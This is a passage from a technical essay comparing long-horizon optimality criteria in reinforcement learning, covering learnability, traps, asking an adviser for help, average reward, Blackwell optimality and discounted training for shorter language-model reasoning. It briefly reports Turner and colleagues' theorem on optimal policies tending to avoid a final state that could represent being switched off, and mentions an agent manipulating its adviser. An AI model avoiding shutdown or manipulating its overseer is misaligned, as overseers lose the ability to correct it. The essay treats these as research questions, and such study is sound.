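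At γ = 0.85 the trial is worth 0.4825, so a Bayesian agent pulls the known arm. Pulling it gives no new information, so the agent's beliefs never change and it never tries the other arm. If that arm is good, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever, so its regret is 0.5 and it is not asymptotically optimal.

At γ = 0.9 the trial is worth 0.505 and the agent makes it. A failed trial lowers normalised value by (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. This loss vanishes as γ goes to one, while the loss from missing a good arm stays at 0.5.

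A more pessimistic agent must be more patient to make the trial. An agent that gives the good arm probability p makes the trial when its expected lifetime, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds the odds against the arm, (1 − p)/p. The lifetime must therefore exceed 9 steps for p = 0.1, 99 for p = 0.01 and 999 for p = 0.001. Any agent with p > 0 makes the trial once γ is close enough to one, although at any fixed γ a small enough p prevents it.

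*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies for each γ learn the class. The two-arm example illustrates the proof. A family of policies that always tries the unknown arm once has regret 0 if the arm is good and (1 − γ)/2 if it is bad, which averages 0.45(1 − γ) over the prior. The Bayes-optimal agent minimises average regret, so its average is at most 0.45(1 − γ). Since the arm is good with probability 0.1, the agent's regret in that case is at most ten times its average, or 4.5(1 − γ). This bound is below 0.5 exactly when γ > 8/9.

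The theorem is compatible with Orseau's result that Bayesian agents are not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau's agent keeps a single discount sequence, whereas here γ rises while the prior stays the same, so the loss from exploring eventually falls below any fixed expected gain. The theorem also assumes that the class of environments is learnable, and the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

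### A trap

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard example of a class that is not learnable. In one environment, taking action a first leads to the best reward forever, and taking action b first leads to the worst reward forever. In the other environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent takes a first with probability q, its regret is 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These add up to 1 at every γ, so the regret is at least ½ in one of the environments, however patient the agent is.

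An agent that chooses wrongly on the first step still counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action after that gives a reward of 0, so 0 is the best value available. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, in case one contains a hidden reward.

The same problem affects much of the theory of learning in MDPs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) observes that most known regret bounds either assume an environment without traps or divide time into episodes. In episodic learning, either the environment returns to its initial state after each episode, or regret compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts each episode in the state the agent has reached. In the second case, a trap adds regret only in the episode when the agent falls into it, because the optimal policy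 also starts later episodes in the trap. Algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That would be unacceptable in an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless it could first train in a reliable simulation.

Each trap environment is learnable by itself, since an agent that knew which one it was in would choose correctly. Learnability is therefore a property of the class of environments, and it depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose instead that there is a single environment in which a fair coin decides which action is good, and the agent can't see the coin before acting. Every policy then achieves the best possible value, ½, so regret is zero. The agent's prospects are the same as before, but regret is now measured against a policy that doesn't know which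 action is good either.

A designer could require only Bayes-optimality instead of a guarantee for each environment. An agent that gives the first environment probability 0.6 would then take action a, for an expected value of 0.6. Kosoy resists this option because it guarantees only a good average over the prior. A Bayes-optimal agent may avoid a harmless action forever if its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that the action leads to disaster.

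### A trial whose date depends on γ

An agent may also explore for a limited time and then stop for good. Suppose the unknown arm either pays 0 before step k and 1 from then on, where k can be any whole number, or never pays. An agent with discount factor γ pulls the known arm until step N = 1/√(1 − γ), tries the unknown arm once, and then keeps pulling whichever arm paid more.

At γ = 0.9999, the agent tries the arm at step 100. If the arm opened at step 50, the agent has missed 50 better rewards, and its regret is 0.0025. If the arm never opens, the failed trial causes a regret of about 0.00005. But if the arm opens at step 1,000, the agent never finds out, and its regret is 0.45. At γ = 0.999999, the agent tries the arm at step 1,000, just as it opens, and the regret in that environment is 0.

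For any fixed k, if γ is close enough to one, the agent tries the arm after it opens, and the steps before that trial carry only about √(1 − γ) of the weight. The family therefore learns the class, but none of its members is asymptotically optimal, because each tries the arm only once and misses any arm that opens later.

At every γ, some environment in this class still causes a regret of nearly ½. But learnability only requires regret to go to zero in each environment as γ approaches one, and the rate can differ between environments. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* both use this to show that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. The designer lists the environments and, for each γ, uses a policy with low regret in the first j of them. If j grows slowly enough as γ approaches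 one, each environment is eventually among those where the policy has low regret.

| Problem | Policy | Asymptotically optimal at fixed γ? | Regret goes to zero as γ goes to one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown arm | Bayesian agent, prior 0.1 | only above γ = 8/9 | yes |
| Pair of traps | any | yes | no, at least ½ in one environment |
| Arm that opens at an unknown step | one trial, at step 1/√(1−γ) | no, at any γ | yes |
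| Choosing n | best n for each γ | yes | yes |
| Choosing n | one fixed n | yes | no, tends to ¼ |

The two requirements don't always conflict. In the problem of the late-opening arm, suppose the agent tries the arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it gets a reward. If the arm opens at step k, the agent finds out before step 2k. If the arm never opens, the fraction of steps spent trying it goes to zero. This policy doesn't depend on γ, and it both learns the class and is weakly asymptotically optimal.

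### Classes without traps

As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short series of mistakes loses too much reward in any of its environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that countable classes of bandits, environments in which each outcome depends only on the current action, are learnable. The agent usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others with a frequency that falls towards zero. If it tries them at random, infinitely often but with probability going to zero, the same policy is also asymptotically optimal for every fixed γ.

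The essay states that a class of finite communicating environments is also always learnable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo its mistakes.

At a fixed γ, however, the time needed to undo a mistake never becomes negligible. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in one place and can wander to a spot from which returning takes ten unrewarded steps. At γ = 0.99, being there lowers the best available value by 0.096 at any age. The weights e^(−√k)/√k make the horizon grow with age, so the loss shrinks to about 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000.

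Leike and colleagues turn this into a condition that they call recoverability. They compare an agent that acts optimally from the start with one that follows the worst possible policy for a time and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the expected difference between the values still available to the two agents goes to zero as the switch comes later. If the effective horizon grows without limit, every finite weakly communicating environment is recoverable. (Weakly communicating means that the agent can travel between all states except some that it leaves for good whatever it does.) With geometric discounting, such environments generally aren't recoverable, because recovery would have to become faster as the agent ages.

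Their theorem then connects the two orders. An agent has sublinear undiscounted regret if

- the environment is recoverable,
- the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero in expectation,
- the discount weights are positive and never increase, and
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Each condition on the discount prevents a particular failure. An agent has no incentive to act well on steps with no weight. If the weights rise and fall, it may make its serious mistakes on the low-weight steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent may repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

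Thompson sampling with the weights e^(−√k)/√k meets all these conditions in any countable class of finite weakly communicating environments. Its regret per step therefore goes to zero. By the weighted-mean argument, its discounted regret also goes to zero as γ goes to one, even though the sampler does not use γ.

The converse of the theorem is false. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, an agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm otherwise, loses a total reward of only 10 in its first 1,000 steps. But at γ = 0.99, its value is at least 0.01 below optimal at each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to zero.

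Recoverability is necessary even for an agent that knows the environment, because without it such an agent can have linear regret. Suppose the agent chooses once between a reward of 0.5 per step forever and a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.9, the second option has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the first has 0.5, so the discount-optimal agent takes the second and, after the ten steps, loses 0.5 per step forever.

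Bayesian agents can also avoid failures of learning if they become more patient with age. Leike explains that in finite ergodic MDPs, where the agent keeps returning to every state, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, so the fraction of the horizon spent exploring shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

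In the two-arm example, with the weights 1/(k(k+1)) and a prior of 0.1, the agent plans from the start to pull the known arm for 15 steps and try the other at step 16, though step 17 is equally good. It waits because the loss from a failed trial shrinks over time relative to the rewards still to come.

None of these guarantees covers environments outside the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that learns all bandits but fails badly in another environment. In the example, action A always gives reward 1 and action B always gives reward 0. The policy takes B as long as its observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches to A for good when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the policy takes B at most about 2.2 times on average, so its regret vanishes as γ goes to one. In an environment that produces this sequence forever, the policy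 never takes A and its regret is 1. The wider class of finite communicating environments includes this one, but a policy that learns the wider class can still fail in a similar way on more complicated sequences, such as one that marks the whole numbers with no repeated prime factor.

A Bayes-optimal agent can fail in a different way when the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. In another of the essay's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that an action that loses reward now will bring a long period of reward later. The promise proves false, and the observations then spell out a new one with a later date. Under some priors, the agent keeps taking the action for a fixed fraction of its expected lifetime, so its regret doesn't vanish as γ goes to one, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

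### Asking an adviser

To learn in a class with traps, the agent needs information that it can't safely gather by itself. In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an adviser provides this information. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result.

In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lower the best value achievable in the limit as γ goes to one, which is Kosoy's definition of entering a trap. It must also take some Blackwell optimal action there with a probability above a fixed ε. The adviser therefore has to be safe but can be quite unskilled, so always delegating would not be enough. If two safe arms give rewards of 1 and 0.5, an adviser who picks between them with equal probability is acceptable, but an agent that always delegates to that adviser has a regret of 0.25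 at every γ.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes a finite MDP and the adviser's behaviour in it. It then works as follows:

1. It divides time into intervals of length T. At the start of each interval it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and begins to follow a policy that is Blackwell optimal under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
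3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees, including the adviser's choice, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

In the pair of traps, if the agent draws the first hypothesis, it wants to take action a. The adviser would never take a under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser takes the good action, which rules out one hypothesis, and the agent needs no further help.

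Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. If it kept every hypothesis with nonzero probability, it might keep asking for help about remote dangers. A lower cut-off makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, and longer intervals reduce the loss from changing plans, but both increase the loss from learning. To balance these effects, Kosoy lets the cut-off η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the interval length T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The regret is then at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that vanishes as γ goes to one.

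| γ | Expected lifetime | (1−γ)^(1/4), the scale of the regret | (1−γ)^(−1/4), the scale of the delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 − 10^(−8) | 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 − 10^(−12) | 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

So a more patient agent asks for help more times in total, but on a smaller share of its steps. The real bounds are larger than these figures by factors that depend on the problem. One of these factors is about N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses it is about 32, so even if every other factor is 1, the regret bound is uninformative until γ is within about a millionth of one.

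Kosoy points out that the algorithm is not anytime, because the designer must set η and T for a particular γ. The theorem also requires γ to exceed the Blackwell discount factor of every hypothesis, and that factor can be extremely close to one even in a small MDP.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a harder problem, in which only the adviser knows the reward function and the environment need not be an MDP. The adviser may make mistakes, but the larger the loss from an action, the less likely the adviser must be to take it. The adviser's sensitivity to losses in normalised value must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the agent's time-scale, roughly 1/(1 − γ). When only the next reward matters, an adviser with a fixed sensitivity to that reward meets this condition, because one step's reward makes up about 1/t of the normalised value and the adviser's sensitivity on the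 normalised scale is therefore of order t.

The essay allows for events that corrupt the adviser, such as manipulation by the agent, but only if the adviser avoids them as though the agent would behave as badly as possible afterwards. It also assumes that the adviser in some sense knows the true environment, which Kosoy calls unrealistic. If the adviser has only beliefs about the environment, and those beliefs are well calibrated under the agent's prior, the agent approaches the best performance possible given the adviser's beliefs. The agent can therefore still fall into a trap that the adviser doesn't know about.

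Later research removes the restriction to finitely many states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lets an agent ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns to similar situations. It leaves open whether an agent with a single, undiscounted run in an MDP with irreversible actions can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in the horizon. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does so, even with infinitely many states, under standard assumptions from online learning. The agent still needs the mentor, and states must be similar enough that an answer about one is useful in another.

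### When a loss counts as a trap

Kosoy's definition of a trap depends on the limit, and Kosoy acknowledges that it can give unhelpful answers. If the world contains a state that the agent can neither avoid nor escape, as the heat death of the universe might be, then every policy ends with the same reward forever. No action changes the value in the limit, so nothing counts as a trap.

Suppose all rewards stop after a million steps, and the agent's first action decides whether it earns 1 or 0 per step until then. An agent that chooses wrongly loses all the reward it could have earned. Its regret is 1 − γ^1,000,000, which is almost exactly 1 at γ = 0.9999 but about 0.01 at γ = 1 − 10^(−8). The regret vanishes as γ goes to one because the first million steps receive a shrinking share of the total discount weight. This environment and the version with the two actions swapped therefore form a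 learnable class.

At a fixed γ, Kosoy describes a trap as an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value, so whether an action is a trap is a matter of degree. By that standard, the wrong choice is still a trap at every γ, because it loses all the value. But some temporary setbacks count as traps too. If an action leaves an agent without reward for the next 1,000 steps, and the agent could otherwise earn 1 per step forever, the action loses 99.996% of the value at γ = 0.99, 9.5% at γ = 0.9999 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999999.

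Kosoy compares the limit to the study of algorithms, where researchers usually start with how running time grows with input size, although users care about inputs of a particular size. The corresponding quantity for an agent is its regret at a particular γ. Learnability alone does not determine this regret, because the definition sets no rate at which regret must fall as γ goes to one.

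## Choosing an optimality criterion for an agent

A designer who wants an agent to act well for a very long time has five main criteria to choose from. They differ in which limit they take first, what they leave out and what conditions the environment must meet.

| Criterion | Order of limits | What it ignores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | the horizon goes to infinity while γ stays fixed | nearly everything beyond a few effective horizons | bounded rewards |
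| Average reward | the horizon goes to infinity for each policy, then the designer picks the best policy | reward gathered in any finite time | a finite MDP and, for most learning methods, mistakes that the agent can undo |
| Blackwell optimality | the designer finds the best policy for each γ, then γ goes to one | how close to one γ must be | a finite MDP |
| Horizon that grows with age | patience and elapsed time grow together | losses that the agent can no longer recover | tests that take a vanishing share of the agent's life |
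| Guarantee for a stated horizon m | none | everything after step m | a known m |

The last criterion is the easiest to check, because a designer can run the agent for m steps and add up the reward. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers usually report undiscounted totals over runs of a fixed length, even for agents trained on discounted reward. But the best policy for a stated horizon generally depends on the time left. In basketball, for example, a shot from beyond half court is optimal only in the final seconds. The agent also has no reason to avoid harm that arrives after step m. If the problem has a uniform value, the designer can do almost as well without knowing m.

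### The dispute over discounting

Practitioners usually use a fixed γ, even for tasks that never end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that this is a mistake for agents that use function approximation, which compute actions with a compact formula, such as a neural network, instead of looking them up in a table with an entry for every state.

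Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy exists when policies are stored as a full table, with an entry for each state. A compact formula can't represent every policy, and among those it can represent, the one with the highest value from one state may not have the highest value from another.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, x and y, but can't tell them apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. Action a gives a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y, while action b gives 0 in x and 1.05 in y.

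| Policy | Value from x at γ = 0.9 | Value from y at γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| Always b | 0.497 | 0.553 | 0.525 |

At γ = 0.9, neither policy is better from both states. Mixing the actions at random doesn't change this, because choosing action a more often raises the value from x and lowers the value from y. The average reward does rank the policies, and so does the discounted value when γ is above about 0.952, because b is then better from both states.

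A designer could combine the values of different states into one score by taking a weighted average. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on where the agent starts, because a long-lived agent may never return there. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. The score then equals the average reward for every γ. If the first state follows this long-run distribution, every later state does too, so the expected reward is the same at every step. Discounting a constant reward has no effect after normalisation. In the example, b scores (0.497 + 0.553)/2 = 0.525, its average reward.

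An ordinary discounted algorithm does not necessarily maximise average reward. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that chooses repeatedly between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 five steps later. If both choices return the agent to the start at the same time, the reward of 2 is better in the long run, but the agent chooses it only when 2γ⁵ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.87.

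Naik and colleagues also object to letting γ go to one. Taking the limit before maximizing over policies makes the objective equivalent to average reward. Maximizing first gives a Blackwell optimal policy, but the designer doesn't know how large γ must be, and many learning algorithms become unstable as γ rises.

They therefore recommend maximising average reward directly, and claim that a best representable policy then always exists, which is too strong. A score makes any two policies comparable, but an infinite set of policies may still have no best member. For example, many neural networks give every action a positive probability. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, making the first action slightly more likely always raises such a network's average reward. This failure is mild, since the designer can get the average as close to 1 as they like.

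A more serious problem is that the average reward may depend on where the agent starts. Suppose the agent stays permanently in one of two rooms that it can't tell apart. Action a gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, while b does the reverse. Neither always taking a nor always taking b has the higher average reward from both rooms. The designer again has to weight the starting states, as discounted methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly already do. The case for average reward over discounting is therefore strongest when each policy's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state.

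### What discounting makes easier

Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but they describe what a designer gives up by not discounting. The theory of discounting applies whether or not the agent can get stuck in part of the environment. Discounting also guarantees that value iteration, which repeatedly updates value estimates, converges. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so after 100 rounds this bound is 0.003% of its original size at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the bound doesn't shrink, and basic value iteration may never converge. Average-reward methods fix this by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward.

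Using average reward removes the need to tune γ. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid where the smallest adequate γ was about 0.83. Lower values led to worse policies, and values much closer to one slowed learning. But a γ below the theoretical minimum can still work better in practice. They cite a result by Petrik and Scherrer that, when rewards are rare, lowering γ can reduce estimation error by more than the error it adds through short-sightedness.

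In tasks that end, average reward can't rank the policies that finish, because they all have an average of 0. To fix this, Dewanto and Gallagher add a step that sends the agent back to the start, so that the task repeats forever. In two test environments, an average-reward learner on the repeating task found a policy as good as the one a total-reward learner found on the original task, and found it faster.

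Converting an episodic task into a continuing one, by resetting after each episode, can change which policy is optimal. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 per episode and takes ten steps, including the reset, while another earns 6 and takes five. The first has the higher total per episode, but the second has the higher average per step, 1.2 against 1. The conversion suits a machine that repeats a job all day, but not an agent that should do each job as well as possible.

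### Average reward when some moves are final

Most methods that learn to maximise average reward assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake. In a multichain MDP, a policy can leave the agent in one of several regions that it then never leaves, and some regions may be much better than others. A robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb has made a choice of this kind. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give three learning algorithms for such environments. The first works as follows:

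1. It groups the states using the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities. Within a group, the agent can travel between any two states without leaving. It only passes through states that belong to no group.
2. It learns the best average reward available inside each group.
3. It treats each group as a single state where the agent can either stop, and receive that group's average as a one-off reward, or leave through one of the exits. Q-learning solves this smaller problem.
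4. It converts the solution into a policy for the original environment. The agent follows the best internal policy in groups where it should stop, and heads for the chosen exit in the others.

Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability one, every policy the algorithm produces after some finite time has the best average reward from every state. But the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that time. For comparison, they cite a method that finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a finite number of samples, but it works by converting the problem into a discounted one.

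The algorithm also needs data from every region, including those an agent can't leave. A single agent with one life can't collect such data, so the designer needs a simulator or several agents. The method finds the best long-run policy in an environment with traps, but it doesn't make learning there safe.

Because average reward doesn't depend on what happens in any finite time, the first algorithm can take a needlessly bad route to a good region. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent in a loop with an average reward of 2/3 per step should leave for a region where the reward is 1. It can go straight to the exit and lose K, or take one more step and gain 2. Their implementation takes the quickest route and loses K, however large K is.

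The third algorithm is designed to find the best bias as well as the best average, using discounting. It first subtracts the estimated best average from every reward, so the discounted totals stay bounded as the discount factor γ approaches one. This also eases the rounding problem when γ is too close to one. At γ = 0.99999999, for example, rounding to seven digits made the totals for reward streams A (3, then 1 forever) and B (0, then 1 forever) equal. With the average of 1 subtracted, their totals are 2 and −1.

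Yu and Heidt tested the algorithms on 100 random environments with 20 to 147 states. The first algorithm's policy achieved the best average reward from about 96% of states, but it earned much less than the others before settling into a region. The third came close to the first on average reward and close to a bias-optimal policy on early reward. The second, which seeks an approximate solution to the average-reward equations, had the best early rewards but achieved the best average from fewer states. Yu and Heidt call these results preliminary. The algorithms updated every action in every state in turn, which is easier than learning from what an agent encounters.

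### Raising the discount factor during an agent's life

Since a low γ makes learning easier and a high γ gives better long-run decisions, a designer might raise γ as the agent gains experience. But if the agent always plans as if its current γ were permanent, it may keep abandoning its plans, because a plan optimal under one value may not be under the next.

In Hutter's waiting problem, the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it stops at step k. With a constant discount factor γ, it stops near step 1/√(1−γ). Alternatively, γ could rise with age and equal 1 − 1/(4k²) at step k.

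| Present step | Present γ | Planned stopping step (the next is equally good) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9975 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.999975 | 200 |

The agent always plans to stop at about twice its present age, so it never stops and earns nothing. An agent that kept any one of these values of γ fixed would have stopped and collected at least ½. An agent with a moving horizon fails in a similar way, although here each plan extends infinitely far ahead.

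Raising γ more slowly can avoid the problem. If γ is 1 − 1/(10k) at step k, the agent stops at step 10 or 11 and receives at least 0.9. However, the designer may not know the safe speed, because it depends on the environment.

Raising γ over time also can't undo choices the agent has already made. At γ = 0.9, for example, the agent prefers a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards to 0.5 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the normalized discounted value of the first option is only 0.096, compared with 0.5 for the second, but an agent that has already chosen the first can't go back.

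A designer who wants patience to grow with age can instead weight each step by its date, which keeps plans consistent. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the agent plans from the beginning to stop at step 2, and it does. But it receives only ½, so consistency doesn't ensure a good result. The designer can also prevent an agent from acting on a succession of conflicting plans by raising γ only between training runs and deploying the last policy.

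### A theorem that depends on the criterion

The choice between average reward and Blackwell optimality can change a general conclusion about how agents behave. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues study which actions are optimal under most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states of an environment. One theorem shows that when an agent can end up in any of several final states, where it stays forever, average-optimal policies tend not to end in any particular one of them. This matters for AI safety because one of those states might represent the agent being switched off.

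The theorem doesn't hold for Blackwell optimal policies. Suppose an agent can go straight from the start to a final state A, or walk through a corridor of ten states and then choose between final states B and C. One of the 14 states gives a reward of 0 per step and the other 13 give 1. We consider every possible choice of the zero-reward state.

| Position of the 0 | Number of cases | Average-optimal endings | Blackwell optimal endings |
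|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | A, B or C | A, B or C |
| A | 1 | B or C | B or C |
| Corridor | 10 | A, B or C | A |
| B | 1 | A or C | A or C |
| C | 1 | A or B | A or B |

Under average reward, avoiding A is optimal in all 14 cases, and ending in A is optimal in 13. Under Blackwell optimality, ending in A is the only optimal choice in 10 cases, and avoiding it is the only optimal choice in one. Blackwell optimality can break ties between policies with equal averages because it takes into account even a single step without reward, which doesn't affect the average.

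Blackwell optimality and average optimality lead to the same long-run distribution over states when only one such distribution has the highest average reward, because every Blackwell optimal policy is also average optimal. If all 14 rewards differ, for example, then under either criterion the agent ends up in whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward, which is A in only a third of the arrangements. Ties have probability zero when the designer draws the rewards from a continuous distribution, but they are common in practice because many tasks give a reward of 0 in nearly every state.

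### Short answers from language models

Breaking ties in favour of earlier reward can also be useful. Language models that reason step by step before answering often produce far more text than they need, wasting time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* treats each answer as an episode in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is one step. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected undiscounted reward is its accuracy, regardless of the answer's length.

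With discounting, a correct answer that ends at step τ is worth γ^(τ−1). If p is the model's accuracy and L is the mean length of its correct answers, the expected discounted reward is

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) + a remainder of order (1 − γ)².

As γ goes to one, the term p dominates, so accuracy comes first. Among equally accurate policies, the next term is best when L is smallest. A Blackwell optimal policy is therefore one of the most accurate policies and, among those, has the shortest correct answers on average. The paper proves that such a policy exists if the set of available policies is finite.

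If γ is too low, the preference for short answers can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and its correct answers take 2,000 tokens, while another is right 78% of the time and its correct answers take 500. At γ = 0.9999, the first scores 0.66 and the second 0.74. The more accurate model scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99998. The theorem therefore shows that discounting removes only unnecessary length when γ is close enough to one for the models and questions concerned, not that a model can always give shorter answers without losing accuracy.

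In the experiments, the discount applied only to the reward for correctness and counted only reasoning tokens, so shortening the final answer or its formatting did not increase the reward. Training used group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same question. Discounting shortened the answers, so the discounted runs sampled more of them to keep the total number of tokens comparable. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), discounting substantially reduced mean answer length while matching the first-attempt accuracy of undiscounted training. These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly, since the theorem describes optimal policies and training may not find one.

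Average reward would not be useful for this task because each episode ends. Undiscounted total reward would measure accuracy but would not penalize needlessly long responses.

### When the agent is averse to risk

For a risk-averse agent, letting the discount factor γ go to one can give a different result from letting time go to infinity. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, the agent's risk parameter θ is negative, and discounting shrinks it to θγⁿ after n steps. If γ is fixed, θγⁿ approaches zero as n grows, and the agent eventually settles on a rule that is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. If n is fixed and γ goes to one, θγⁿ approaches θ, and the agent remains as cautious at step n as it was at the start.

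The paper notes that the two limits can lead to entirely different policies. A simplified version of its example, which leaves out some small transition probabilities, shows how. Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles:

- The bold choice pays 8 on the next step with probability ½, and nothing otherwise.
- The cautious choice pays 1 immediately and 8 on the next step with probability 0.1.

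The bold choice has a mean of 4 and the cautious one a mean of 1.8, so a risk-neutral agent with γ near one takes the bold choice. For an agent with θ = −1, ignoring the discount within a round, the bold choice is worth as much as a guaranteed reward of 0.69 and the cautious one as much as 1.11, so the cautious choice is optimal under the risk-sensitive average.

A discounted agent with θ = −1 starts out cautious and becomes bold once θγⁿ rises above about −0.58. This happens after about 54 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 550 at γ = 0.999. For every γ between about 0.32 and one, the agent is eventually bold forever, but at any given step it is cautious if γ is close enough to one. (At lower values of γ, the delay of one step makes the 8 worth too little, and the agent stays cautious.)

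A designer who solves the discounted problem and keeps the rule the agent finally settles on would therefore get the wrong policy for the risk-sensitive average, however close γ is to one. The rule for the first step gives the right policy here at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999.
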